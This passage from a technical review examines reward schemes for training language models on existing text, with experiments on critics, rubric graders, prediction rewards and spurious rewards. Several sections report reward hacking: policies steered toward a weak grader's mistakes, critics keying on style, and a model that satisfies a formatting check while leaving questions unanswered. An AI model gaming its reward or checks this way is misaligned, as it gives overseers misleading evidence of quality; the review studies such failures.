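On Countdown, RARO nearly matches RLVR without using the checker. On DeepMath, it achieves about 60% of RLVR's improvement. The likelihood reward, the kind used in VeriFree and next-chapter prediction, helps in mathematics but does almost nothing for poetry. That fits the trouble such rewards have with long answers, though Cai and colleagues tested their own versions of them.

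They also removed parts of the method one at a time, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath. Accuracy fell from 41.3% to 38.6% without ties and to 35.4% without the old pairs; the latter is about the level of supervised fine-tuning. They call ties crucial, but each score has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the 2.7-point drop without ties could easily be chance.

The poetry result is the most relevant to open-ended writing, but it is harder to interpret. The experiment replaces the judge during training but still relies on one, GPT-5 alone, to score the poems. The rewards for both the policy and the critic fluctuated during training, as did the poems' scores, although the overall trend was upward. Cai and colleagues suggest that some of this fluctuation may reflect real ambiguity, since several styles can be equally good. It could also mean that the policy and critic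 were each adapting to the other's latest behavior.

### Detecting quality or detecting style

A critic can often distinguish expert answers from the policy's by style alone. Suppose doctors wrote terse reference answers, while the policy opens every answer by thanking the user for the question. The critic can tell them apart by checking for the thanks, so the policy learns to leave it out without improving its diagnoses.

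Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this warning about any critic trained simply on expert text against model text. Their method, R-AIRL (Reasoning Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning), puts both kinds of writing on both sides:

| | Expert's working | Model's working |
|---|---|---|
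| Good examples | The original | Reaches the same final answer as the expert |
| Bad examples | The original with errors inserted | Reaches a different final answer |

The corrupted expert answers keep the expert's style but contain bad reasoning. If the expert wrote that three boxes of four pens hold 3 × 4 = 12 pens, a corrupted copy might have 3 + 4 = 7 instead. A critic that recognizes only the expert's style would accept both answers.

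The critic gives each token a probability $D$ of belonging to a good example, and the reward is $\log D - \log(1 - D)$. The reward is 2.2 for a probability of 0.9, zero for 0.5, and −2.2 for 0.1. Fanconi and colleagues tried scoring every token, every fifteenth token, and only the last. Scoring only the last token usually worked best. The table compares that version with supervised fine-tuning on the same expert answers. MedReason is a set of clinical reasoning questions.

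| Accuracy (%), fine-tuning → R-AIRL | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | MedReason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 → 85.8 | 48.1 → 48.5 | 65.4 → 67.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 → 80.6 | 47.2 → 43.3 | 79.5 → 77.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6 → 90.4 | 53.9 → 55.6 | 67.4 → 68.9 |

R-AIRL wins seven of the nine comparisons, but only its three wins on GSM8K are large. The other differences are within about 2 points, roughly the margin of error, except for the loss on MMLU-Pro. GSM8K was the only dataset with human-written solutions. Fine-tuning on short human solutions can damage a model that already reasons well, so some of R-AIRL's lead there may come from a weak baseline. The main comparison doesn't test this because it leaves out the untrained models.

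Scoring every token failed badly in one case, leaving Qwen2.5-7B at 38.4% on GSM8K. These denser rewards were better at finding mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues took correct solutions, changed one number or operation in each, and looked for the sharpest drop in the critic's reward. With Llama, the drop fell within one token of the error 65.8% of the time, against about 12% by chance. The paper's headline figure is 86.1%, but it allows seven tokens either way, and chance alone would give 56%. The inserted errors may also resemble the ones the critic trained on.

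The bigger limitation is that R-AIRL sorts the model's answers by whether they match the expert's final answer, and an essay or a poem has no final answer to match. This sorting is close to the exact matching that RLVR already uses, although Fanconi and colleagues describe it as verifier-free. The corrupted expert texts would be easier to adapt to open-ended writing. A program could insert a contradiction into an essay or swap two steps of an argument, but it is much less clear how to corrupt a poem so that only its quality suffers. Fanconi and colleagues tested only arithmetic, medicine and science.

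RARO doesn't take these precautions, but in mathematics its critic did learn more than style. Cai and colleagues had the 1.5-billion-parameter model answer each DeepMath question 16 times, then used its critic to run a knockout tournament between the answers, which raised accuracy from 41.3% to 53.6%. The same model wrote all 16 answers, so style could hardly have separated the right ones from the wrong ones. Poetry has no equivalent test, and style is a large part of what makes a poem good, so a critic that relies on it isn't necessarily wrong.

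### Writing the criteria down

Cai and colleagues say that it is hard to work out what their critic prefers, and that its preferences can change a lot during training. A rubric is easier to inspect because people can read it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes rubrics as a middle ground between right-or-wrong checks and people's preference rankings. A grader, usually a language model, decides whether a response meets each criterion, and a program adds up the verdicts. With weights $w_k$ and verdicts $g_k$ of 1 or 0, the reward in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) is

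$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Criteria with negative weights describe faults, and a response that avoids a fault earns the absolute value of its weight. Suppose a rubric assigns 5 points to naming the right drug, 3 to giving the dose and −2 to recommending an unnecessary scan. A response that names the right drug, omits the dose and doesn't recommend the scan earns $(5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7$.

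Documents can supply the grader's criteria. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to extract from each research paper the goal the researchers were pursuing and a list of features that a good plan for reaching it should have. The policy sees only the goal and writes a research plan. A frozen copy of the original policy then grades the plan using the list. The grader is no more capable than the policy was at the start of training, but it sees criteria drawn from a finished study.

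Machine learning experts spent 225 hours evaluating the results. They preferred the trained model's plan to the original model's for 70% of the goals, and they approved 84% of the extracted criteria. This is much more human evaluation than most of these methods have had. But the experts judged the plans without carrying them out, so the study can't show whether the plans they preferred would have led to better research. The criteria may also favour the approach the original researchers took, even if another would have worked as well.

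### When the rubric prefers the machine

Rubrics can also reward the wrong kind of writing. In September 2026, researchers at Meta described a test of this on their research blog. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), the researchers took published computer science papers, removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion, and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Other models then compared the replacement with the original, judging each pair in both orders.

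Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as both writer and judge, and the judges preferred the machine's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the pairing. When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for each task, the machine's version scored higher every time. The rubrics tended to reward broad coverage and smooth prose and to penalize things the human authors had left out on purpose. For example, an introduction that leaves the details for later scores lower than one that covers the whole paper.

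This preference extends beyond research papers. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) reports that language models prefer their own writing to that of Nobel Prize winners. If GPT-5 has the same bias, RARO's 25% win rate against expert poems is too high, although its lead over the other trained models should be less affected.

Meta's remedy is Reinforcement Learning from eXpert-Aligned Rubrics (RL-XAR). A model writes rubrics by following a set of instructions, and the researchers revise those instructions until the rubrics score the experts' passages above the policy's. They then train the policy on the rubrics and repeat the process to find the weaknesses that remain in its writing. This resembles RARO's contest between critic and policy, except that the critic's knowledge is in written instructions.

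In a preliminary test on 52 sections, the researchers used eight papers to revise the instructions and five to check them. In the five papers used for checking, human sections scored 4.2 points below the model's before the revisions and 2.76 points above after seven rounds. The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B on 2,243 sections from 561 papers. A larger Qwen model graded its writing during training, and GPT-5.6 graded the final results.

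| Kind of writing | Before training | After training | Best other model reported | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper sections (lowest of three rubrics) | – | 9.6 | – | 10 |
| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 | 10 |
| Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 10 |

The scale sets human writing at 10 on each rubric, so a score of 9.6 means that the model's sections had nearly as many of the features the revised rubrics reward as the originals did. It doesn't mean that readers found them nearly as good. The researchers had chosen those rubrics because human text scored higher on them. Fanconi and colleagues' warning about style applies here too. Experts could score higher because a rubric rewards good judgement, or because it rewards habits that are more common in human papers. The results on the five separate papers show that the revised instructions work on new examples, but not which explanation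 is right.

The researchers compared sections written for their own papers without knowing which model had written each one, and they preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times out of 18. Readers of the stories preferred it 19 times out of 20. Results that lopsided are very unlikely to be luck, even with so few judgements. But both comparisons were against the untrained model, so they show that RL-XAR improved Qwen's writing, which is much less than solving the problem of AI slop, as Jason Weston, one of the researchers, claims to have done. The poor Wikipedia result, which Meta partly blames on the Qwen grader, also casts doubt on that claim.

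Novaknown reported in late September that nobody outside Meta had tested the method. A month later, Weston's group returned to expert-aligned rubrics in *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents the rubrics as a way to make AI research agents communicate better with people.

### What weak and strong graders let through

Even a good rubric needs a grader that applies it correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured what happens when the grader makes mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader in each run. A panel of three frontier models applied the same rubrics to the same responses, but its verdicts were not used in training.

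Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of newly accepted criteria that all three panel members rejected. Newly accepted criteria are those the grader had just begun to accept, and this share is the *exploitation rate*.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
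| Exploitation rate, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

Before training, about 10% of GPT-4o-mini's medical verdicts gave credit that the panel's majority would have refused. By the end, about two-thirds of the new credit was undeserved, because training had steered the policy towards the grader's mistakes. The real rates may be higher, since a verdict didn't count as a mistake if even one panel member dissented. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical grader, performance on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger grader, it was still improving at the end of training.

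The graders made three kinds of mistake in roughly equal numbers. They accepted partial answers, such as a recommendation to check blood pressure when the criterion requires both blood pressure and kidney function. They gave credit for things the response only implied. They also accepted loose matches. For example, they might count a general remark about the liver as naming a particular enzyme. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions.

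Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper warning sign. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write responses, and measured how much less probable those responses became when the rubric was removed. This difference should shrink as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With the weak grader, the difference stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept rising until the end or close to it, so they were no help in deciding when to stop.

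Scale has also proposed reducing the exploitation itself with "rubric dropout", a one-line change recommended in a September 2026 post on Scale Labs' *Blog*. The name comes from a technique that switches off random parts of a neural network during training. Rubric dropout presumably leaves random criteria out of the score, so that the policy can't depend on fooling the grader about any one of them.

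A better grader can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. Even when the model was trained with the stronger grader, strong judges using the rubrics preferred it to the original, while strong judges without them preferred the original. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most criteria could be met by including specific content, and a longer response with more claims is more likely to include it.

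Judges without rubrics aren't a reliable standard either, since such judges preferred machine-written sections to the experts' in Meta's test. But the rubrics in both experiments were biased towards covering everything. Expert documents could help correct this because they show what a knowledgeable writer chose to leave out, and Meta tried to use that information in its revised rubrics. Its evaluation with GPT-5.6 guards against errors by the Qwen grader, but GPT-5.6 applied the same learned rubrics and would miss anything they didn't cover, which only the 38 human comparisons could have caught.

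## Do gains on reasoning tests come from the prediction target?

Most of these papers report that a model trained to predict hidden text does better on reasoning tests, and they attribute the gain to the prediction target. But the training also uses a lot of computation and gives the model practice at writing out long reasoning before it answers. It usually starts from a model that could already solve some of the test problems. The scores might have risen just as much with a different target, or even with a reward unrelated to the text.

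### What one prediction costs

With 256 positions per step and eight chains of thought of up to about 8,192 tokens for each position, a single step of RPT can generate

$$256 \times 8 \times 8{,}192 \approx 16.8 \text{ million}$$

tokens, or about 65,500 for each position. Ordinary pre-training learns from nearly every token it reads, so 16.8 million tokens of text would give it about 16.8 million predictions instead of 256. Many of the thoughts probably stop well short of the limit. But even at 1,000 tokens each, predicting one position in every thousand across the web would mean generating eight times as much text as the web contains.

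Dong and colleagues show that RPT keeps improving with more computation. A smooth curve closely fits the model's accuracy at six points between steps 100 and 1,200, but the curve has three adjustable parameters. It also covers only RPT, so it doesn't show what the same computation would have achieved in ordinary pre-training.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues do make that comparison for RLP, although they use "compute-matched" and "compute-equivalent" for several different things. In the strictest version, they convert the cost of RLP into a number of pre-training tokens:

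$$T_{\text{flop}} = n \times l \times b \times s + T_{\text{input}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of thoughts per position, $l$ the sequence length, $b$ the number of positions per step, $s$ the number of steps and $T_{\text{input}}$ the amount of text. With 16 thoughts, 512 positions, 200 steps and 170 million tokens of text, the paper's total is about 6 billion tokens. This implies that $l$ is about 3,600, roughly the length of an average document plus a thought of the maximum length. The baseline therefore trained on 35 times as much text as RLP, but RLP still led by about 5 points.

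This match is reasonable but rough. The formula counts each token of a thought once, though the model has to write it and then process it again to learn from it. The baseline also used the same learning rate as RLP, which is very low for pre-training, and a better-chosen rate might have narrowed the gap.

In the main results for Qwen, the baseline trained on the same text as RLP but did not use the same amount of computation. Its mathematics score still rose from 24.35% to 30.77%, close to RLP's 31.74%. RLP's overall lead came from science, where its score rose from 34.50% to 39.68% while the baseline's fell to 32.01%.

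For Nemotron, however, RLP's short run would use about as much computation, at the same 35-to-1 rate, as pre-training on 9 billion tokens, far less than the baseline's extra 200 billion. Extra computation therefore can't explain Nemotron's large gain.

RLP could also need less compute than these figures show. Qwen's average fell only from 42.17% to 41.38% with 4 thoughts per position instead of 16.

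### Gains from rewards that carry no information

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's test scores without teaching it anything new, by making it use an existing ability more often. Researchers call this *elicitation*. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed how large the effect can be. They took Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, and trained it on mathematics problems with five different rewards.

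| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding responses by coin flip produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. This is partly because the model often writes Python code while solving a problem, even though it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its responses contained code, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to over 90%. Even without this training, making the model begin by saying it would use Python raised its accuracy by 15 points.

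The same rewards mostly failed on Llama and OLMo models. The gains also shrank on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended. On that test, every reward except ground truth changed Qwen's accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. In the revised abstract of February 2026, Shao and colleagues advise testing methods on several model families, because large gains on Qwen may not reflect real improvements in capability.

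It's still unclear why random rewards work. Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's limit on each update. If a token's probability can rise by at most 20%, a token at 0.80 can reach 0.96, but one at 0.05 can only reach 0.06. This limit could favour whatever the model already tends to do. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate that this bias is too small to teach the model anything. They also report gains from random rewards on Llama and QwQ models. They argue that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because it produces fewer wrong answers for the rewards to reinforce.

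Qwen's training data may also have included the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, cites an experiment in which models received the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama3.1-8B for 3.8%.

Contamination can't be the whole explanation, though. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, using checkpoints from the training of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model. At the end of the main pre-training stage, random rewards raised accuracy by only 4.3 points on average. After another 5 billion tokens of more carefully selected text, the average gain was 26.8 points, mostly because of very large gains in four of the eight runs. The effect varied widely across twelve checkpoints from this later stage,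 with average changes ranging from −11.8 to +26.8 points.

In one experiment, random tokens replaced the training questions, leaving nothing to solve. With random rewards and an instruction to solve the maths problem, the best of 32 runs still improved its score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. Training that contains no arithmetic can apparently make a model much better at it, so a higher test score doesn't show that the model learned from the text or the reward.

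Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that papers on reinforcement learning often measure gains against a weak baseline. If training improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model prompted with some worked examples, which requires no training.

### What the prediction studies rule out

RLP's results look a lot like elicitation. Nemotron's score on MMLU, which largely tests knowledge, rose from 54.12% to 78.76%. But RLP trains the model only on its own thoughts and uses the text just to score them, so the text could hardly have taught it enough facts to explain the rise. The subject of the text also mattered little. Training Qwen on science text alone raised its mathematics average from 35.96% to 49.17%, slightly more than training on mathematics text alone (48.23%).

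The length of the model's thoughts mattered far more. When they were limited to 64 tokens, training lowered Qwen's average from 34.03% to 11.50%. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, training raised it to 42.17%. The prediction target was the same each time, so much of the gain depends on the model learning to write out its working at length, or not unlearning it.

The reward still seems to matter somewhat. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained Qwen with their version of RPT on as many positions as RLP used, the model's mathematics average rose only from 35.96% to 36.66%, and its science average didn't improve. This isn't a clean control, because there is no update when every thought in a group misses the token. A run with random rewards would be a better control, but neither RPT's nor RLP's main experiments include one.

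Some of the other studies have stronger controls. In *BLEUBERI*, random rewards didn't reproduce BLEU's gains. Training on Golden Goose's new questions beat further training on old ones. Its first model had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, and Shao and colleagues found that such models barely improved under almost all of their rewards. That makes elicitation a less likely explanation for Golden Goose's gains.

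Testing other model families also helps show whether the gains come from the prediction target. RLP improved Nemotron, RLPT improved a Llama model, and JEPO's experiments used only Llama. RPT's main experiments, VeriFree and next-chapter prediction all used Qwen models. None of these is the Qwen2.5-Math model with the strange coding habit, but they may have other habits that training could bring out.

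A more direct test of the prediction target would be to score each group of thoughts against a token from an unrelated document. The model would get the same practice at thinking, kind of reward and amount of computation, but the reward would no longer depend on understanding the passage. If its reasoning scores rose just as much, the prediction target would not be the cause of the gains. Gurung and colleagues' reward for chapter plans already uses an unrelated chapter in a similar way, to penalize vague plans.

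Competitors have also rerun several of these methods. Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested RPT, *BOW* tested simplified versions of both RPT and RLP, and the comparison of likelihood rewards tested VeriFree, RLPR and JEPO. These reruns changed the models or the methods, so they aren't exact replications. The RLP version in the Nemotron experiment was only a side branch, so the experiment isn't an example of a released model trained with RLP.

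### When a model can learn from its own attempts

If prediction rewards mostly bring out existing abilities, they should work poorly on a model that doesn't have many yet. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) tested how early reinforcement learning becomes useful by applying RLVR to checkpoints saved during the pre-training of a 1-billion-parameter model. The model was pre-trained on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them from mathematical text.

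After 4 billion tokens, RLVR raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. From about 10 billion tokens, it beat supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and matched the usual sequence of fine-tuning followed by RLVR. The model saw no worked solutions during RLVR, so it could evidently learn from its own attempts quite early.

But the 18% comes from the best of four runs, and some runs at that stage didn't improve at all. A good run and a bad run had almost identical training rewards, so a rising reward didn't mean the model was learning to reason. On the harder MATH problems, RLVR helped at every stage but never did as well as fine-tuning on worked solutions.

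Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied the same question with chess, where a program can check every move. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of possible lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding a model only if it got every move right.

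The better a model predicted human games before reinforcement learning, the better it solved puzzles afterwards. With the most reinforcement learning, the rank correlation between prediction error and puzzle accuracy was −0.99. Models that had seen more games also improved faster. When total computation was small, nearly all of it was best used for pre-training. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total computation grew. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed a similar pattern.

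On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mainly raised the probability of correct moves that already had a high probability in the chess models. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely. In the larger models, it raised the chance of solving a puzzle on the first attempt but hardly changed the chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. *RL Excursions* found improvement in both single-attempt and multiple-attempt success when the model had not first trained on worked solutions, so the order of training may affect whether a model learns new approaches.

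The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because a model can benefit from reinforcement learning early, especially on easy problems in a subject its training data covers well, even when more pre-training would be a better use of compute. Neither study used hidden text as the target, and both had exact checks. Predicting prose gives a noisier reward, which would probably be harder for a weak model to learn from.

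RPT avoided the problem by starting from a model that could already reason. RLP succeeded with base models, but much of its training text consisted of worked solutions or questions and answers. We can't infer from either setup what would happen if an early checkpoint were trained this way on novels, court judgments or news reports.

### Which kinds of answer the tests cover

The table shows what the main methods trained on and how researchers tested them. A test counts as checkable if a program can mark the answers against a key or run them as code.

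| Method | Training material | Models | Tests | Checkable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet-STaR | Technical and general web pages | Mistral 7B | Grade-school maths, everyday knowledge | All |
| RPT | Competition maths with solutions | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Next tokens, maths, multiple-choice exams | All |
| RLP | Worked solutions, papers, textbooks, web questions and answers | Qwen3, Nemotron | Eight maths and science benchmarks | All |
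| RLPT | Wikipedia, papers, discussions, maths questions | Llama-3.2, Qwen3 | Knowledge, science, maths and logic | All |
| Golden Goose | Maths forum, textbooks, code, security pages | ProRL-1.5B-v2, Qwen3-4B | Maths, code, science, cybersecurity | All |
| VeriFree | Questions with very short answers | Qwen3 | Multiple-choice exams, maths | All |
| JEPO | Maths problems and proofs | Llama 3.1 | Maths answers, probability of reference proofs | All but the proofs |
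| *NOVER* | Reasoning, social stories, translation and others | Qwen2.5 | The same kinds of task | Some |
| Next-chapter prediction | Novels | Qwen2.5 | Readers' preferences | None |
| *BLEUBERI* | Everyday requests with reference answers | Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1 | Mainly a model judge's scores | Few |
| RLVRR | Requests with reference answers | Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1 | Model judges, plus knowledge, maths and code | Some |
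| RARO | Maths problems and poems | Qwen2.5 | Two maths tasks, one poetry task | Two of three |
| RL-XAR | Paper sections, stories, Wikipedia articles | Qwen3.5-27B | Rubrics and a few human comparisons | None |

The first five methods come closest to the original idea of learning from existing text, and all their main tests have checkable answers. The methods tested on longer writing mostly train on requests with reference answers, or on expert documents that supply a critic or a rubric, with next-chapter prediction as the main exception.

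Some of the exams include law and history, but a multiple-choice question about contract law lets the model recognize the right answer or eliminate the wrong ones. A tenant who asks whether to withhold rent needs the model to find out which facts matter, explain the risks and say when to see a lawyer. Writing a history essay requires choosing among causes and dealing with evidence against that choice. The tests for the first six methods wouldn't show whether training had made a model better or worse at either task.

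## Which qualities of a good response go unrewarded?

Every method in this family rewards agreement with existing text, either directly or through a grader built from that text. Agreement is evidence of quality only if the text is good and suits the request. For example, a response that agrees with a repair manual can still be wrong if the manual contains a mistake or describes a different car.

### What agreement misses

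A reference answer written in 2020 would list 82 moons for Saturn. Astronomers have since confirmed many more, so an outdated answer now matches the reference better than a current one. Common misconceptions do more damage because they appear in many texts. If 60% of the pages on a subject repeat a myth, exact matching trains a model to predict the myth every time, and a log-probability reward trains it to give the myth a probability of about 0.60. A model might learn to associate such claims with careless pages and predict them without endorsing them, but that doesn't help when the reference is the answer the model is supposed to give.

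An accurate response may still not suit the person asking. Suppose someone wants a bread recipe and mentions that she has a frying pan but no oven. A flatbread recipe would help her, but it would score badly against a reference recipe for a baked loaf. Books and web pages mostly address a general reader, so a hidden passage taken from them can't reward attention to what this person said. A reference answer written for her request could, if its writer noticed that she has no oven. *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing* (2025), an overview on Gwern.net, suggests that personalization, together with intensive search, is critical to making mediocre model output good.

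An answer that is better than the reference may also go unrewarded. If a textbook proves a theorem in two pages and the model finds a correct proof in five lines, the two proofs may have few words in common, and thinking of the short proof may not make the textbook's steps any more likely. RLVR doesn't have this problem with numerical answers, because any method that reaches the correct number earns the full reward. The problem gets worse as the reference specifies more of the response, so it is slight for a one-word answer and serious for an essay.

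Originality suffers because a model trained with exact matching learns mostly from the predictable choices in a text, even when the text is full of surprising ones. Suppose the model must predict the next word of a story after "The moon hung over the harbour like a". A conventional guess earns the reward if the writer chose "lantern", but if the writer chose "subpoena", all eight guesses will probably miss and the model will learn nothing from the example under GRPO. A log-probability reward does respond to "subpoena", but no sensible reasoning would have singled out that word.

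Structure across a long text is hard to reward because most of these methods score a small piece at a time. Predicting a sentence in chapter 20 of a detective novel may require remembering a clue from chapter 2, but the model never has to plant a clue itself. Overlap scores cover whole responses but depend little on paragraph order. If a response copies a 200-word reference but puts its four 50-word paragraphs in reverse order, BLEU falls only from 1 to about 0.98. RLVRR checks the order of keywords only within each key point, so it would give this response full marks for content if each point stayed inside one paragraph.

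The reward can discourage a model from admitting uncertainty. If a model has a 30% chance of naming the right year for a battle, guessing earns 0.3 on average under exact matching, while "I'm not sure" earns nothing. A log-probability reward favours honest probabilities, but users don't see those, and nothing teaches the model to mention its doubts. Better references wouldn't solve this, because the historian who wrote the reference knew the year and had no reason to hedge. How much the model should hedge depends on what it knows, which the historian's text can't show.

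Most hidden text gives a model no reward for refusing harmful requests. If a page explains how to make a poison and the program hides one of the steps, the model earns the reward by supplying that step. Books and web pages contain few refusals to learn from, because their authors were not responding to requests. A collection of requests and reference answers can include refusals, and a model trained on it may learn to refuse where the reference writers did.

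The table gives rough judgements of how well each kind of target rewards these qualities. The judgements are inferred from how the rewards work, because no experiment has compared all the targets. The first two rows show qualities that the targets reward better, for contrast.

| Quality | Next token | Hidden passage | Probability of a reference | Overlap with a reference | Learned grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
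| Facts the source gets right | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Usual format and length | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Truth where the source is wrong | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Usefulness to this asker | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Improvement on the reference | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Originality | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Structure across a long text | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
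| Candour about uncertainty | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Refusal of harmful requests | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |

The learned grader gets "partly" so often because it can reward any quality, but only if its examples or criteria show it. A rubric could give points for admitting doubt, but one drawn from confidently written textbooks probably wouldn't.

### Why probable text need not be good

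Rewards based on probability can also lead people to confuse probable writing with good writing. Good writing is fairly probable under a good language model, but the most probable writing is not the best, as researchers found several years before these methods existed.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had GPT-2 continue web pages using several methods. Beam search tracks several promising continuations and looks for the most probable one overall. Given the opening of a story about unicorns in the Andes, it repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Sampling at random from the model's probabilities avoided the loops but produced nonsense. For each kind of text, the table shows the perplexity under GPT-2 and how often the text ended in a repeating loop.

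| Text | Perplexity | Ends in a loop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28 |
| Most probable token each time | 1.50 | 73.66 |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94 |
| Random sampling | 22.73 | 0.22 |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36 |

*Nucleus sampling*, the paper's proposed method, picks at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 95%. This excludes the thousands of very unlikely tokens that make randomly sampled text incoherent, and the resulting text is about as predictable as human writing.

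Some of this was a defect of GPT-2. Holtzman and colleagues found that almost any phrase became more probable each time it was repeated, which isn't true of human writing. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) attributes the problem to the training objective, which gives too much probability to repetition and common words. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues added a term that lowers the probability of unwanted tokens, and people then preferred text produced by beam search to text produced by nucleus sampling.

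But a perfect model would have a version of the same problem. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, with a log-probability of −51. A typical sequence has about 60 heads and a log-probability of −67. Each typical sequence is far less probable than 100 heads, but there are so many of them that the coin almost always produces one. In the same way, the most probable page has the most predictable word at every point, and hardly any real page is like that. Holtzman and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice, offer a reason specific to language: people avoid stating the obvious, and a word that everyone could have predicted gives the reader very little information.

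In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 GPT-2 continuations spread across a wide range of probabilities. Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell, a pattern they call the *likelihood trap*. For a prompt about a company changing its phone menu to steer customers towards email, a continuation at −229 was gibberish, one at −86 was reasonable, and one at −23 repeated the prompt. Fewer than 0.5% of GPT-2's ordinary samples were probable enough to fall into the trap. Reinforcement learning is riskier than sampling here because it makes the highest-scoring outputs more common, however rare they were at the start.

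### Rewarding a model's own probable text

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when training rewards probable text directly. They were trying to fix a different problem, which is that a program can check whether a response obeys an instruction such as "use !?!? instead of bullet points", but not whether the response is useful. After training on this check alone, a model asked to define preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads listed the four words with the right punctuation but didn't define them.

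Yoon and colleagues reasoned that an empty answer should be improbable given the request, so they added a bonus for probability. If $y$ is the response, $x$ the request without the formatting instructions and $\ell(y; x)$ the average log-probability per token under a frozen copy of the original model, the reward was

$$r = r_{\text{check}} + 0.1\,e^{\ell(y;\,x)}$$

with the bonus paid only if the response obeyed at least one of the instructions. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and had GPT-5.6 Sol rate the quality of its responses from 1 to 10.

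| Training | Prompts with all instructions obeyed (%) | Quality | Average log-probability | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Check alone | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Check plus probability bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| Check plus bonus within limits | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| The same without the upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

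With the bonus, log-probability recovered to above its original level, but the responses became long and repetitive. The share of distinct token pairs fell from 0.713 to 0.177. The bonus was only about 0.02 at the original model's average log-probability and 0.05 at the trained model's, while the check was worth up to 1. But if every response in a group obeys the instructions, their rewards differ only by the bonus, and GRPO scales up that difference.

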